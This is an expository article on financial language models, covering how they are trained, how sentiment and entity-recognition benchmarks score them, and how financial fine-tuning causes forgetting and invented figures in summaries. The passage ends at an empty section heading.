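# Financial language models: what benchmark scores show and miss about reasoning and instruction following

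## Financial language models and the tests they are given

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A financial language model is one that developers have also trained on financial material, such as company filings, market news or exam questions. Companies and university groups have released such models since 2019, and have mostly judged them on end tasks. These are narrow jobs with a checkable output, such as deciding whether a headline is good or bad news for investors, or picking out the company names in a loan agreement.

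Most specialised models begin as a general model that another organisation trained. The fairest comparison for a specialised model is with this base model, since the two differ only in the financial training.

### Three stages of training

*Demystifying Domain-adaptive Post-training for Financial LLMs* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2025), from Salesforce AI Research, describes three stages that developers use to adapt a general model.

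In continual pre-training, the developer continues training a model to predict the next word, now using plain text from the domain. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models* (2023), Xie, Aggarwal and Ahmad at Amazon continued training an open model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) for 18 days on 23.9 billion tokens of financial news and US regulatory filings.

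Instruction tuning uses pairs of instructions and good responses. For example, an instruction to label the sentiment of a sentence about collapsing shares might be paired with the response "negative". The training process is very similar to the first stage. Ke and colleagues point out that the network still predicts the next token, but the developer masks the instruction so that the network learns only from the response.

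The third stage, preference alignment, trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt to give the better response a higher probability. For an investment exam question, the pair could be a correct next step in the calculation and a faulty one.

Developers do not always use all three stages, and they sometimes combine them. Ke and colleagues run the first two together because training on plain text alone made their model worse at following instructions, an example of catastrophic forgetting. Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, which let researchers see what each stage did.

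### From FinBERT to ODA-Fin

This line of models starts with *FinBERT* (Araci, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. Araci took BERT, a general model that is tiny by current standards (110 million parameters in its smaller version), and trained it further on Reuters financial news and then on sentences with sentiment labels. Araci gave two reasons for this approach. Labelling financial text takes expensive expertise, so a model that needs few labels is valuable. Sentiment models trained on general text also did poorly in finance, where writers tend to use vague expressions instead of plainly positive or negative words. The finished model had a classifier on top and could output only a label. Yang, Uy and Huang (2020) separately trained another model, also called *FinBERT*, on corporate communications at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

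*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, March 2023) describes a model of 50 billion parameters trained from scratch. The training corpus held 363 billion tokens of financial text, much of it from Bloomberg's own archives, and 345 billion tokens of general text. The team wanted one model that would do well on financial work and remain useful for other tasks. Because BloombergGPT has no base model, they could compare it only with other general models of the time. Bloomberg did not release it.

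Two open alternatives to BloombergGPT appeared within three months. In *FinGPT*, Yang, Liu and Wang (2023) proposed adapting existing open models for less than $300 per training run, compared with their estimate of about $3 million for BloombergGPT. A later paper on the same project, *FinGPT* (2023), puts BloombergGPT at $2.67 million and half as many hours of computing, so these figures are best read as orders of magnitude. The saving comes largely from low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on had 3.67 million parameters, while the full model had 6.17 billion.

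The other project was PIXIU, in which Xie, Han and colleagues (2023) produced a model called FinMA. They instruction-tuned the 7- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA on up to 128,640 examples that they made from nine public datasets. FinMA matters here because they also published a test suite with it.

Unlike earlier models, those of 2025 and 2026 are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. This training usually has two steps. First, a much larger model writes worked solutions to financial questions, and the small model learns to imitate the ones that pass a quality check. Then, in reinforcement learning, the small model attempts questions and a program rewards it, mainly for correct final answers. For *Fin-R1*, a project led from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) used 60,091 such solutions generated with the Chinese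 reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from Alibaba, according to *RealFin* (2026). *DianJin-R1* (2025) describes the same two steps with about 38,000 solutions, most of them in Chinese. Fin-o1 (also spelled Fino1) is another model in this group. Liu and colleagues list it among the models that copy the approach of OpenAI's o1 to improve calculation and logical analysis.

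The most recent of these is ODA-Fin, which Cao, Lin and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology describe in *Unlocking Data Value in Finance* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on 318,000 examples with written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on about 12,000 questions that the model got wrong more than half the time. These questions also had to have reference answers of fewer than 16 tokens, because the automatic checker became unreliable on longer ones. The preference for short, checkable answers therefore affects training as well as testing.

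### Why anyone builds one

Size and cost are the most common reasons given for using a financial language model. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters is much cheaper to run than a leading general model, and Liu and colleagues cite lower deployment cost as a main advantage of Fin-R1. Privacy is a related reason. Yang and colleagues say users can tune FinGPT on their own private data, and a firm that has its own copy of a model can in principle keep client documents on its own machines.

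Accuracy is the more contested reason. Cao and colleagues report that the final version of ODA-Fin averaged 74.6 over nine financial benchmarks, 3.1 points above its base model. But GPT-5 mini, a general model from OpenAI with no special financial training, averaged 77.1 in the same comparison. Yim, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASDA* that fine-tuning is often a poor investment, because it is expensive and the expertise it adds stays in one model that the next release may make obsolete. Many regulated firms also reach commercial models only through an online interface, so they cannot retrain them. *ASDA* instead leaves the model unchanged and adds written guidance on financial methods to its prompt, which raised scores on arithmetic questions by up to 17 percentage points. Buyers usually have to choose between these approaches on the basis of benchmark scores.

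### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers. For each item, the evaluator writes a prompt, runs the model, extracts an answer from the output and compares it with the known one. The evaluator's choices at each step can change the score.

A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, while a few-shot prompt also contains some solved examples (five in a "five-shot" test). The model's parameters do not change in either case. Wu and colleagues gave five examples for sentiment and headline tasks but twenty for entity recognition (finding the names of people, organisations and places), because every model they tried needed more help with that task. The zero-shot and few-shot labels can mislead because they do not count examples the model saw in training. In the PIXIU paper, Xie and colleagues compare zero-shot results for FinMA with five-shot results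 for BloombergGPT, but FinMA had already trained on thousands of examples from the same datasets, which arguably helps far more than five examples in a prompt.

A model's score depends partly on how evaluators extract its answers. Where an item had a fixed list of possible answers, Wu and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to each one and took the most probable, so the model could not give an unusable answer. Most later evaluators let the model write freely and then search the text, for instance for a phrase like "the answer is". They count an empty, cut-off or wrongly formatted response as invalid, whatever the model might have got right. Xie and colleagues had people read the responses of some general models because these did not keep to the permitted answers, but a program could score everything FinMA produced. Some of a specialised model's gain on such tests may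 come from practice with the format.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items a model answers correctly. It needs to be compared with a reference point, such as the score expected from random guessing. On three FLARE datasets for predicting whether a stock price will rise or fall, all the models that Xie and colleagues ran scored between 43% and 57%, roughly the same as random guessing.

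Accuracy also works badly when the model has to find things in a text, because there is no fixed number of answers. Evaluators then use precision and recall. Suppose a contract names ten companies, and a model lists eight names, of which six are right. Precision is the share of outputs that are right, 6/8 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the right items that the model found, 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

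F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. If a model lists one of ten correct companies and nothing else, its precision is 1.00 and its recall is 0.10. Its F1 is 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55.

For tasks with several labels, evaluators often use weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label and gives more weight to common labels. It can differ a lot from accuracy. In the Financial PhraseBank, a widely used set of news sentences, Araci counted 59.4% as neutral. A program that always answered "neutral" would therefore reach 59% accuracy but a weighted F1 of only about 0.44. If the three labels had equal weight, its average F1 would be 0.25. Xie and colleagues concede that equal weights are fairer for unbalanced data, but say they kept weighted F1 so that their results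 could be compared with earlier ones.

Finally, the evaluator decides how much the model may write. In a direct-answer test, the model gives only its answer. With chain of thought, it first writes out intermediate steps. Suppose the question is by what percentage revenue grew when it rose from $80 million to $92 million. The direct answer is "15%". A chain of thought would first work out the increase of $12 million and then divide it by $80 million. Evaluators can inspect these steps, though many score only the final answer. Wu and colleagues tested every model without chain of thought to keep the conditions identical.

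### The early suites

A suite is a collection of benchmarks that evaluators run together. Shah, Chawla and colleagues (2022) assembled one of the first for finance, called FLUE, in *When FLUE Meets FLANG*. The paper's website lists FLUE's five tasks as sentiment analysis, headline classification, entity recognition, question answering and structure boundary detection, or finding where the parts of a document begin and end.

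PIXIU's suite, FLARE, built on this. In the first preprint, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) count five tasks and nine datasets, though later papers often mistakenly describe FLARE as having nine tasks. The published version has eight tasks and fifteen datasets. Nine of the fifteen require only a single label, such as "positive", "yes", "rise" or a good credit risk. Two more require the model to pick out names, and two require a number. The last two are summarisation datasets, but in one the model only marks which sentences of an earnings call belong in the summary, so just one dataset in fifteen requires it to write a summary in its own words.

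Xie and colleagues reused public datasets because experts had usually labelled them already and because they cost little. They left out FLUE's boundary task, which was hard to turn into an instruction. Before FLARE existed, Wu and colleagues had already described "a mismatch between evaluation and actual use cases", which arises because evaluators build tests from the datasets they happen to have. The habit lasted, and when Ke and colleagues compared four earlier financial models with public training recipes, they found that the developers of all four had relied on financial tasks with direct answers.

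FLARE tested some reasoning through two numerical datasets, FinQA and ConvFinQA. Their questions about earnings reports often take several steps of arithmetic, though only an exact match with the final number counts. FinMA did worst relative to its rivals on these datasets. The 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 0.94 on the PhraseBank, well above GPT-4's 0.78, but it answered only 6% of FinQA questions correctly, compared with GPT-4's 63%. Xie and colleagues attributed this to the base model, LLaMA, which had been trained on little mathematics. FinMA also had weaknesses outside arithmetic, scoring 0.59 on one entity-recognition dataset and zero on another, which required an output format that was not in its training data.

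A bank or an analyst choosing a model will often see only the first kind of number. If the model scores 90% on sentiment labels, the buyer can conclude that its label will match the human one about nine times in ten on similar sentences with a similar prompt. But the buyer usually wants to know whether the model can work through a company's accounts, do everything an instruction asks, and avoid inventing figures that aren't in the filing. How far can the buyer infer this from the 90% score?

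## What sentiment and entity-recognition scores measure

How useful a 90% sentiment score is to a buyer depends on who chose the labels, what they were looking for, and how many ways a model can reach the same answer.

### How people labelled the sentences

Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013), in *Good Debt or Bad Debt*, describe how they built the Financial PhraseBank at Aalto University. They downloaded English-language news about companies listed on the Helsinki stock exchange and picked 10,000 articles at random. They then kept only sentences that contained something from their list of financial terms and positive or negative expressions. This left 53,400 sentences, from which they sampled about 5,000.

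Three researchers and thirteen master's students, mostly in finance, accounting and economics, labelled the sentences. They took an investor's viewpoint and chose "positive", "negative" or "neutral" according to the effect the news might have on the share price. They had to use only what the sentence stated, not anything else they knew about the company. Five to eight people labelled each sentence, and the majority label became the correct answer.

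Annotator agreement is how often two people give the same item the same label. On 150 sentences that all sixteen people labelled, the average pair agreed 74.9% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% on positive versus negative, but only 75.2% on positive versus neutral. Malo and colleagues attribute this to "company glitter", the upbeat way in which firms describe themselves. One of their borderline sentences says that a partnership will give a shipping company the chance to update its fleet, which could be read as good news for investors or as just public relations.

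Because of these borderline cases, a PhraseBank score depends on which sentences the evaluator keeps. The annotators were unanimous on only 2,259 of 4,840 sentences. Malo and colleagues' classifier had a weighted F1 of about 0.82 on the unanimous sentences and 0.72 on the full set, calculated from their figures for the three labels. A model that already scores high may also gain points just by learning where these sixteen annotators drew the line between positive and neutral.

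FiQA, the other standard sentiment dataset, comes from a 2018 competition and contains 529 headlines and 774 microblog posts (Maia, Handschuh and colleagues, 2018, *WWW'18 Open Challenge*). Annotators scored each company or other target in a text separately from -1 to 1, so the same headline can be positive for one firm and negative for another. The organisers measured how close sentiment predictions came to these scores, using measures such as mean squared error.

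Later evaluators wanted three labels instead, so they had to decide which scores count as neutral. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) puts the cut-offs at -0.1 and 0.1, which makes 84 of 1,106 items neutral. *Enhancing TinyBERT for Financial Sentiment Analysis Using GPT-Augmented FinBERT Distillation* (2024) puts them at -0.5 and 0.5, which makes 823 of 1,113 neutral. A program that always answered "neutral" would get 8% of the first version right and 74% of the second. FiQA scores from two papers can be compared only if both used the same cut-offs.

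FinBERT is an encoder, a network that represents a whole text as numbers but does not write anything, and Araci's classifier converts those numbers into a label. A generative model writes a word, which the evaluator matches to one of the permitted labels. In both cases F1 uses only the label, so a model that gives "positive" a probability of 51% gets the same credit as one that gives it 99%.

### One sentence and several routes to its label

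The sentence "operating profit rose to EUR 13.1 million from EUR 8.7 million" has the label "positive". A model can get that label from the words "profit" and "rose", and it could give the same answer without the two figures.

An analyst reading this sentence would also want to know the growth rate and whether the growth will last. The rate is the increase from 8.7 to 13.1 divided by 8.7, or 51%. Whether the growth will last depends on its cause, which could be new customers or the sale of a building. Neither the annotators nor the model has to work out any of this to label the sentence.

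The model could also have answered "positive" by comparing the two figures without calculating the growth, or because it had trained on hundreds of similar sentences with that label. Or it could have worked out what higher profits mean for shareholders, which is closer to what most people mean by reasoning. The evaluator sees the same answer in each case and cannot tell which of these happened.

The examples in Malo and colleagues' paper show how much the label depends on the direction word. "Profit of the accounting period was EUR 0.3 mn" is labeled neutral, and "Profit fell by 33% from the third quarter" is labeled negative. Their classifier used this pattern directly. It looked up each financial term in a list that recorded whether a rise is good (as with profit) or bad (as with liabilities), looked for a word such as "increase" or "plummet", and combined the two. A standard learning algorithm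 then chose the label from the resulting sequence. The program reached the 0.82 mentioned above without doing any arithmetic.

However, a program that only counted positive and negative words from a financial dictionary had a weighted F1 of about 0.54 on the same unanimous sentences, so the task is not trivial. A model has to combine words correctly, because "loss rose" and "profit rose" need opposite labels. It may also need to know how investors think. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that plans to cut 10,000 jobs, which sounds like bad news but might raise investors' confidence. A model that labels such headlines correctly has learned something about finance, but it might understand costs or might just associate layoffs with the label "positive".

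Malo and colleagues also had an annotator review 300 of their classifier's mistakes. A mistake could fall into more than one group. The most common problem, in 43% of cases, was that the sentence needed more context. In another 27%, the classifier had failed to recognise how significant an event was. Only 4% involved a missed change in numbers, and 1% an inability to reason from the text. Better arithmetic would therefore have raised this classifier's score very little.

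### Spans, types and exact matches

In entity recognition, a name's span is the words that make it up, and its type is usually person, organisation or location. Datasets often store both as one tag per word. *Zero is Not Hero Yet* (2023) describes a scheme in which each type has one tag for the first word of a name and another for the rest of the name. All other words get the tag "O", so three types need seven tags.

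Entity-level F1 counts an entity as correct only if the model returns both its exact span and its type. For example, FinLLM Leaderboard's *NER (Named Entity Recognition)* page quotes a loan agreement with Silicon Valley Bank, whose main office is in Santa Clara, California. Suppose the annotators marked the bank as an organisation, and "Santa Clara" and "California" as locations. If a model returns "Valley Bank", "Santa Clara" and "California", all with the right types, "Valley Bank" counts as a wrong output and "Silicon Valley Bank" as a missed entity. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is 0.67.

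Scoring the same output by word is more lenient here. The model tagged five words, four of them correctly (it mistagged "Valley" as the start of the name), and the annotators tagged six. Precision is therefore 0.80, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.73.

The correct span for an entity is often a matter of convention. For the *FiNER-ORD* dataset, Shah, Gullapalli and colleagues (2023) labelled 201 financial news articles from 2015. Their rules leave out titles such as "CEO" but include "The" in "The Wall Street Journal". "Google India" is labelled as an organisation, and "Kenyan" gets no tag because it is an adjective. Two of the authors labelled every article separately and agreed on about 97% of 5,546 entities, but they followed a written guide that they updated as they went.

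A model given only a short prompt cannot know such rules. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented headline in which "Mr. Musk" adds features to Twitter and comments on China. The right span could be "Mr. Musk" or "Musk", Twitter could be an organisation or a product, and China could be a location or an organisation. The correct tags depend on what the user wants them for, so an entity score partly measures how well a model has learned one team's rules.

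The older loan-agreement dataset has a more serious problem. For *Domain Adaption of Named Entity Recognition to Support Credit Risk Assessment* (2015), Salinas Alvarado, Verspoor and Baldwin annotated eight agreements from US regulatory filings, five for training and three for testing. They automatically tagged every "lender" and "borrower" as a person. Shah and colleagues later found that these two words make up 83% of the person words in the test set and 45% of all the words with an entity tag, so a model can score well by spotting them. In one of Salinas Alvarado and colleagues' own experiments, a model had an overall F1 of 0.80 but found only 16 of 56 organisation words, so it would be a poor tool for a bank that wants to know which companies are in its contracts.

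Shah and colleagues also tested whether training on the loan agreements helps a model with news. They trained RoBERTa-large, a general encoder, on the loan data and tested it on FiNER-ORD, where its weighted F1 was 0.17. Its F1 was 0.76 when they trained it on FiNER-ORD's own articles instead. Despite these flaws, both the BloombergGPT evaluation and FLARE use the loan-agreement dataset.

### Small encoders against large models

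If these tasks needed much reasoning, large general models should beat small encoders easily. Lu and Huo (2025), in *Financial Named Entity Recognition*, tested this on FiNER-ORD. They trained two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, on the dataset and compared them with six general models, which they only prompted. BERT had a weighted F1 of 0.874 and RoBERTa 0.879. Every general model did worse:

| General model | No examples | Five examples | Five examples with chain of thought |
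|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.791 | 0.820 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.740 | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.778 | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.784 | 0.766 | 0.749 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.787 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.743 | 0.806 | 0.802 |

The chain-of-thought prompts also contained five examples, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns. Only GPT-4o mini improved. Both Llama models got worse, and Lu and Huo noticed that these models often over-analysed the text and tagged words that only hinted at a company. This fits the view that the task leaves little to reason about, but the evidence is fairly weak because the "reasoning" in the examples just listed the people, then the organisations, then the locations, which is little more than the answer.

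Lu and Huo also sorted the general models' mistakes by hand:

- In 31.3% of cases the model misread a name in context, for example by taking the company Johnson Brothers for a person.
- In 26.3% it tagged a pronoun or a generic phrase, such as "German car makers".
- In 21.4% it missed an entity or got its boundaries wrong.
- In 10.7% it tagged a word that only implies an entity. "Google Maps", for instance, is a product, but models tagged it as an organisation.
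- In 10.3% it tagged a nationality, such as "British", as a location.

In 47% of the mistakes, the model tagged a generic phrase, an implied entity or a nationality, none of which the dataset counts as an entity. Some of these are plain errors, but a model that tags "British" as a location may have understood the sentence and only lacked the dataset's rule for nationalities. Unfamiliar rules probably explain part of the encoders' lead, since the encoders learned them from thousands of training sentences. They would also explain why five examples closed about half of the gap for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

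The prompt also affects the score. GPT-4o scored 0.67 on the same dataset when Shah and colleagues tested it, compared with 0.79 when Lu and Huo did. Shah and colleagues' prompt made the model label every word, whereas Lu and Huo's asked for a list of names. The two teams also scored the answers differently.

Results on the other datasets are similar. *Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (Djagba and Younoussi Saley, 2025) collects earlier PhraseBank scores, in which GPT-4 and plain BERT both have an F1 of 86%. FLANG, a 110-million-parameter model from the creators of the FLUE suite, has 92%. On the loan agreements, *A Survey of Large Language Models in Finance (FinLLMs)* (2024) gives 82% for a version of FLANG and 83% for GPT-4, while other financial models score between 61% and 69%.

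All the general models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well have overtaken the encoders. The encoders also had the advantage of training on each dataset. Still, BERT with a classifier on top scores high on both tasks even though it cannot write a sentence or work through a company's accounts, so a high score from a larger model is no evidence that it can do either.

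### High and low scores in one model

In 2025, Djagba and Younoussi Saley retested FinMA-7B-full, a 7-billion-parameter version of the PIXIU project's specialised model FinMA, on most of the original tasks. This version had also trained on share-price prediction. Without examples in the prompt, it had an F1 of 93.9% on the PhraseBank and 83.5% on FiQA. On the loan agreements its entity-level F1 was only 53.9%, rising to 65.8% with twenty examples. It answered 7.4% of FinQA's numerical questions correctly. Its PhraseBank and FinQA scores were both higher than the earlier published scores that Djagba and Younoussi Saley cite, which were 87% and 4%.

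FinMA's PhraseBank score alone gives a badly misleading picture of the model, partly because FinMA was trained on the same dataset. Its developers paired each PhraseBank sentence with ten different instructions, so the dataset supplied 48,450 of the 136,609 training examples. The training data also included 8,281 FinQA questions, yet the model did not learn to calculate from them. A model can learn from examples which phrases go with each of PhraseBank's three labels, but this does not work for FinQA, where almost every question has a different number as its answer.

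FinMA did better on ConvFinQA, answering 36.4% of its conversational questions correctly. This figure is hard to interpret. The standard evaluation script did not work, so Djagba and Younoussi Saley wrote their own. They asked the model for only a number, allowed at most 32 tokens, and usually left the field for background information empty because they considered the questions self-contained. The model had almost no room to write out a calculation, so the test could not show whether doing so would have helped.

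### The case for the short tasks

The best argument for these benchmarks is that they resemble work financial firms need done. Salinas Alvarado and colleagues say bank staff extract details from loan agreements by hand, and a large bank can have millions of these documents in force. Entity recognition also lets a firm follow mentions of a company across news and social media. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) counts twelve internal benchmarks that Bloomberg built for such purposes, five on sentiment and seven on entity recognition. In one sentiment task, the model has to decide whether a news story will raise or lower long-term confidence in a company. BloombergGPT had an F1 of 80%, and none of the three general models Wu and colleagues tested got above 21%.

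How a model arrives at a label matters little for work like sorting headlines. Someone who sorts thousands a day wants the bad news at the top of the list and does not need the model to calculate a growth rate for each one.

Small models also need little computation. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* describes a classifier of 124 million parameters that took under four hours to train without a graphics processor and then scored about 490,000 news items and social media posts. FinBERT is still in use. *From Noisy News Sentiment Scores to Interpretable Temporal Dynamics* (2026) uses it to track the tone of news over time, and *Interpretable Machine Learning for Macro Alpha* (2025) runs it on headlines alone to save computation.

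A benchmark score can mislead even for these jobs. All three projects use the probability of "positive" minus that of "negative", a number between -1 and 1. The usual F1 score depends only on which label gets the highest probability, so it does not test that number.

A classifier may also be used on text unlike the benchmark's. The classifier in *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* agreed with 91% of the labels on held-out Google News headlines, but those labels came from automatic rules. On FiQA, which people labelled, its accuracy was 79%, and its F1 was 0.68 with the three labels weighted equally. It was last tested on 53 posts from StockTwits, a social network for investors, whose writers had marked them as bullish (expecting a rise) or bearish (expecting a fall). It got the direction right for 72% of them, slightly below the 74% it would have got by always answering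 "bullish", because 39 of the posts were bullish. It gave the bearish posts a positive average score, 0.34. The sample is tiny, but a buyer could cheaply run the same check on a few hundred of its own documents.

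## What training on financial text does to other abilities

Training a model on more financial examples can usually raise its sentiment score. It also affects unrelated abilities, because a language model uses the same parameters for all its tasks. An update that makes the model better at labelling headlines can make it worse at writing a summary of a set length, and nothing in the training corrects this unless the data include such summaries. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when later training makes a model lose an ability it already had. End-task benchmarks are a poor way to detect this because they mostly test what the developer has just trained the model to do.

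### Which tokens count

Continual pre-training and instruction tuning measure a model's error in the same way. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, while a probability of 1% costs 4.6. The two stages differ in which tokens they count. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T:

Continual pre-training: loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over every token

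Instruction tuning: the same sum, but only over the tokens of the response

A training example might pair a question about the sentiment of "Retailer cuts its profit forecast" with the response "negative". Instruction tuning masks the question and trains the model to predict only the response. Continual pre-training would also train it to predict the question, so the answer would be one of about twenty tokens.

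Developers often start financial training from a model that already follows instructions because it was trained to answer what users write. Company filings and textbooks contain no user messages, so training on them does not reinforce this habit, and each update can weaken it a little more. For example, textbook exercises often come one after another, so a model that learns to continue textbooks may respond to a question by writing a second question.

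### Llama3-8B-Instruct after each stage

Ke and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama3-8B-Instruct, a general model from Meta, to see what each stage of training did. They prepared three collections of text for continual pre-training. The first was financial text from 70 websites and from books on topics like accounting and investing. The second was general text from public datasets of tasks, explanations and dialogues. The third combined the two.

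None of the three copies beat the original model. After reading the outputs, Ke and colleagues concluded that the copies had forgotten how to follow instructions. They checked this with MT-Bench, a general test of 80 two-turn conversations in which a second language model scores every response from 1 to 10.

| Version of Llama3-8B-Instruct | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 7.89 |
| Continual pre-training, financial text | 1.00 |
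| Continual pre-training, general text | 1.01 |
| Continual pre-training, mixed text | 1.00 |
| Instruction tuning, financial data | 6.21 |
| Instruction tuning, general data | 7.32 |
| Instruction tuning, mixed data | 7.20 |
| Both stages jointly, mixed data | 7.29 |
| Joint training, then preference alignment | 7.36 |

The lowest possible score is 1, and the copy trained on general text totalled only two points above the minimum across all 160 responses. The financial content can't be the main cause of the collapse, because general text caused the same collapse. Much of that general text consisted of tasks with their answers, including maths word problems, but training on them as running text was apparently not enough to preserve the model's tendency to respond.

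Instruction tuning did much less harm. The copy trained only on financial tasks lost 1.7 points, perhaps partly because about a third of those examples need only a label or a name as the answer, while MT-Bench tests full responses. The copy trained on general data also lost about half a point, so the financial data doesn't explain all of the loss. The difference between the general and mixed copies is too small to mean much on a test of 80 conversations.

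The gains from instruction tuning were narrow, though. Ke and colleagues divide their test tasks into similar tasks, which resemble those in the training data, and novel tasks, which don't. Summarising company news is a similar task because the training data contain other news summaries, while credit scoring is a novel one. Instruction tuning raised scores on similar tasks well above the original model's but barely changed scores on novel tasks. Low-rank adaptation, the method FinGPT uses to reduce training compute, gave almost the same result. An evaluator who used only similar tasks, as FinMA's developers largely did, would have missed how little the model improved on novel ones.

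These task averages are weaker evidence than the MT-Bench scores because they cover only datasets that Ke and colleagues chose to illustrate the general trend.

### Training on both kinds of data at once

Developers usually run continual pre-training first and instruction tuning second, so the second stage has to restore the abilities that the first one damaged. Ke and colleagues compared this order with joint training, which uses both kinds of data in the same run. The two losses differ only in masking, so they are easy to combine. Because there was far more plain text than instruction data, Ke and colleagues reduced the plain text to the same size.

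Joint training did better than training in the usual order on both financial and general tasks, whether they were similar to the training tasks or new. The main reason is probably that instruction examples keep appearing during training, which researchers call replay. If an update weakens the model's tendency to answer instructions, the loss on the next instruction examples rises, and later updates restore that tendency. The general text in the mix preserves general knowledge in the same way.

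Ke and colleagues also think that plain text helps with tasks the model has not practised. An explanation of what a bond is can be useful in many tasks, whereas a labelled headline mostly helps with headlines. Their results support this. Adding continual pre-training improved performance on novel tasks, whether it came before or after instruction tuning, and instruction tuning alone did not. The copies that scored 1 on MT-Bench had therefore probably learned something useful from the text but could not express it in an answer.

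The recipe has drawbacks. When Ke and colleagues kept all the plain text, the model did better on general tasks and worse on financial ones. Low-rank adaptation also did much worse than full training when the data included plain text, so developers may not be able to add financial knowledge as cheaply as FinGPT adds tasks. The jointly trained model still scored 0.6 points below the original on MT-Bench. Preference alignment caused little forgetting of its own but closed only a small part of that gap.

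### A similar loss at a bank

In *SPEAR-MM*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern at Capital One, an American bank. They continued pre-training Llama-3.1-8B on the bank's internal documents, and its accuracy on about 1,000 factual financial questions rose by 64.9 percentage points. By that measure alone, the training was very successful.

The results on public tests were very different. The model kept 92% of its original score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, but only 70% on school maths problems and 34% on a harder maths test. It kept 53% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit.

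Its summaries also got much worse. The paper reports that their overlap with reference summaries fell by 90.3 percentage points, although a relative fall of 90% is more plausible because such scores rarely start that high. With one example in the prompt, the reported fall was only 29.4. A single example cannot teach a model to summarise, so the model had probably kept much of this ability but become less likely to use it when asked.

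### Better lists and invented figures

A model can also keep writing fluently but no longer stay faithful to its source text. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), Li and Liu tested this with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an older open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one version on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, including summaries, lists of key points and lists of risk factors. They trained another on the same examples plus 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculation exercises.

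Each model then summarised 240 passages, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from American companies' annual reports. Half of the passages contained only words and percentages, with no absolute amounts, so any sum of money in a summary of these passages must have been invented. A program searched the summaries for currency amounts that the source did not support.

| Model | All 240 passages | 120 without amounts | 120 with amounts |
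|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.4% | 0.8% | 11.7% |
| Financial writing | 82.5% | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| Financial writing, concepts and calculation | 90.8% | 90.0% | 91.7% |

The abstract gives 98% for the last model, but the body and tables give 90.8%, which matches their count of 218 summaries out of 240. The base model's figure of 6.3% is also slightly too high. The program flagged 15 of its summaries, but 14 of those were of annual-report excerpts that did contain amounts. Li and Liu checked these by hand and found that the model had copied the amounts correctly, so at most one of the flagged summaries contained invented amounts.

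One excerpt gave the growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue as 142% and included no sums of money. The base model repeated the 142%. The version trained on financial writing gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million and a decline in operating income, none of which were in the excerpt.

The same figures recurred in summaries of unrelated passages. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of this version's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" in half of those from the version with calculation exercises. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of this version's summaries and 80% of the other's, but never in the base model's output. The models seem to have learned what a financial summary usually contains and included it whether or not it was in the passage. Li and Liu think the models memorised the figures, which is likely, but they did not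 trace them to particular training examples.

At the same time, lists of key points improved from 3.8 to 4.9 on a five-point automatic scale, and lists of risk factors improved from 3.6 to 4.4. A developer who tested only the lists would have concluded that the training had worked, but summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6. There were only ten samples per task, but the fall in summaries is large and agrees with the main experiment.

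Li and Liu also claim that teaching a model to calculate makes it invent amounts more often. A separate version that they trained only on calculation exercises learned some arithmetic, getting 32% of 50 financial calculations right to within 1%, while the base model got none right. But adding the exercises to the financial writing used for training raised the rate of invented amounts from 82.5% to 90.8%.

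The second version had 3,500 training examples and the first had 1,000, so the extra data alone could have caused the increase. To test this, Li and Liu trained a control on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, and flagged 64.6% of its summaries. More data of the same kind had apparently reduced the problem, which suggests that the concept questions and calculation exercises caused the increase.

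This control is weaker than it looks, because on the synthetic passages that Li and Liu inspected, it repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left little room to invent anything. They argue that this does not affect the comparison with the 90.8%, but that comparison uses the same 64.6%. With the calculation exercises, the rate fell from 96.7% to 90.0% on passages without amounts, so the whole increase came from passages with amounts.

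The damage from training on financial writing is much better established, because the difference on passages without amounts is very large and two human annotators agreed on every such case they checked. It is less clear how far this applies to other models. Li and Liu trained one small model on a thousand synthetic examples in a uniform style, which makes it easy to memorise a template. A larger model, or a training set in which many summaries contain no figures, might do far better.

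### How far developers can limit forgetting

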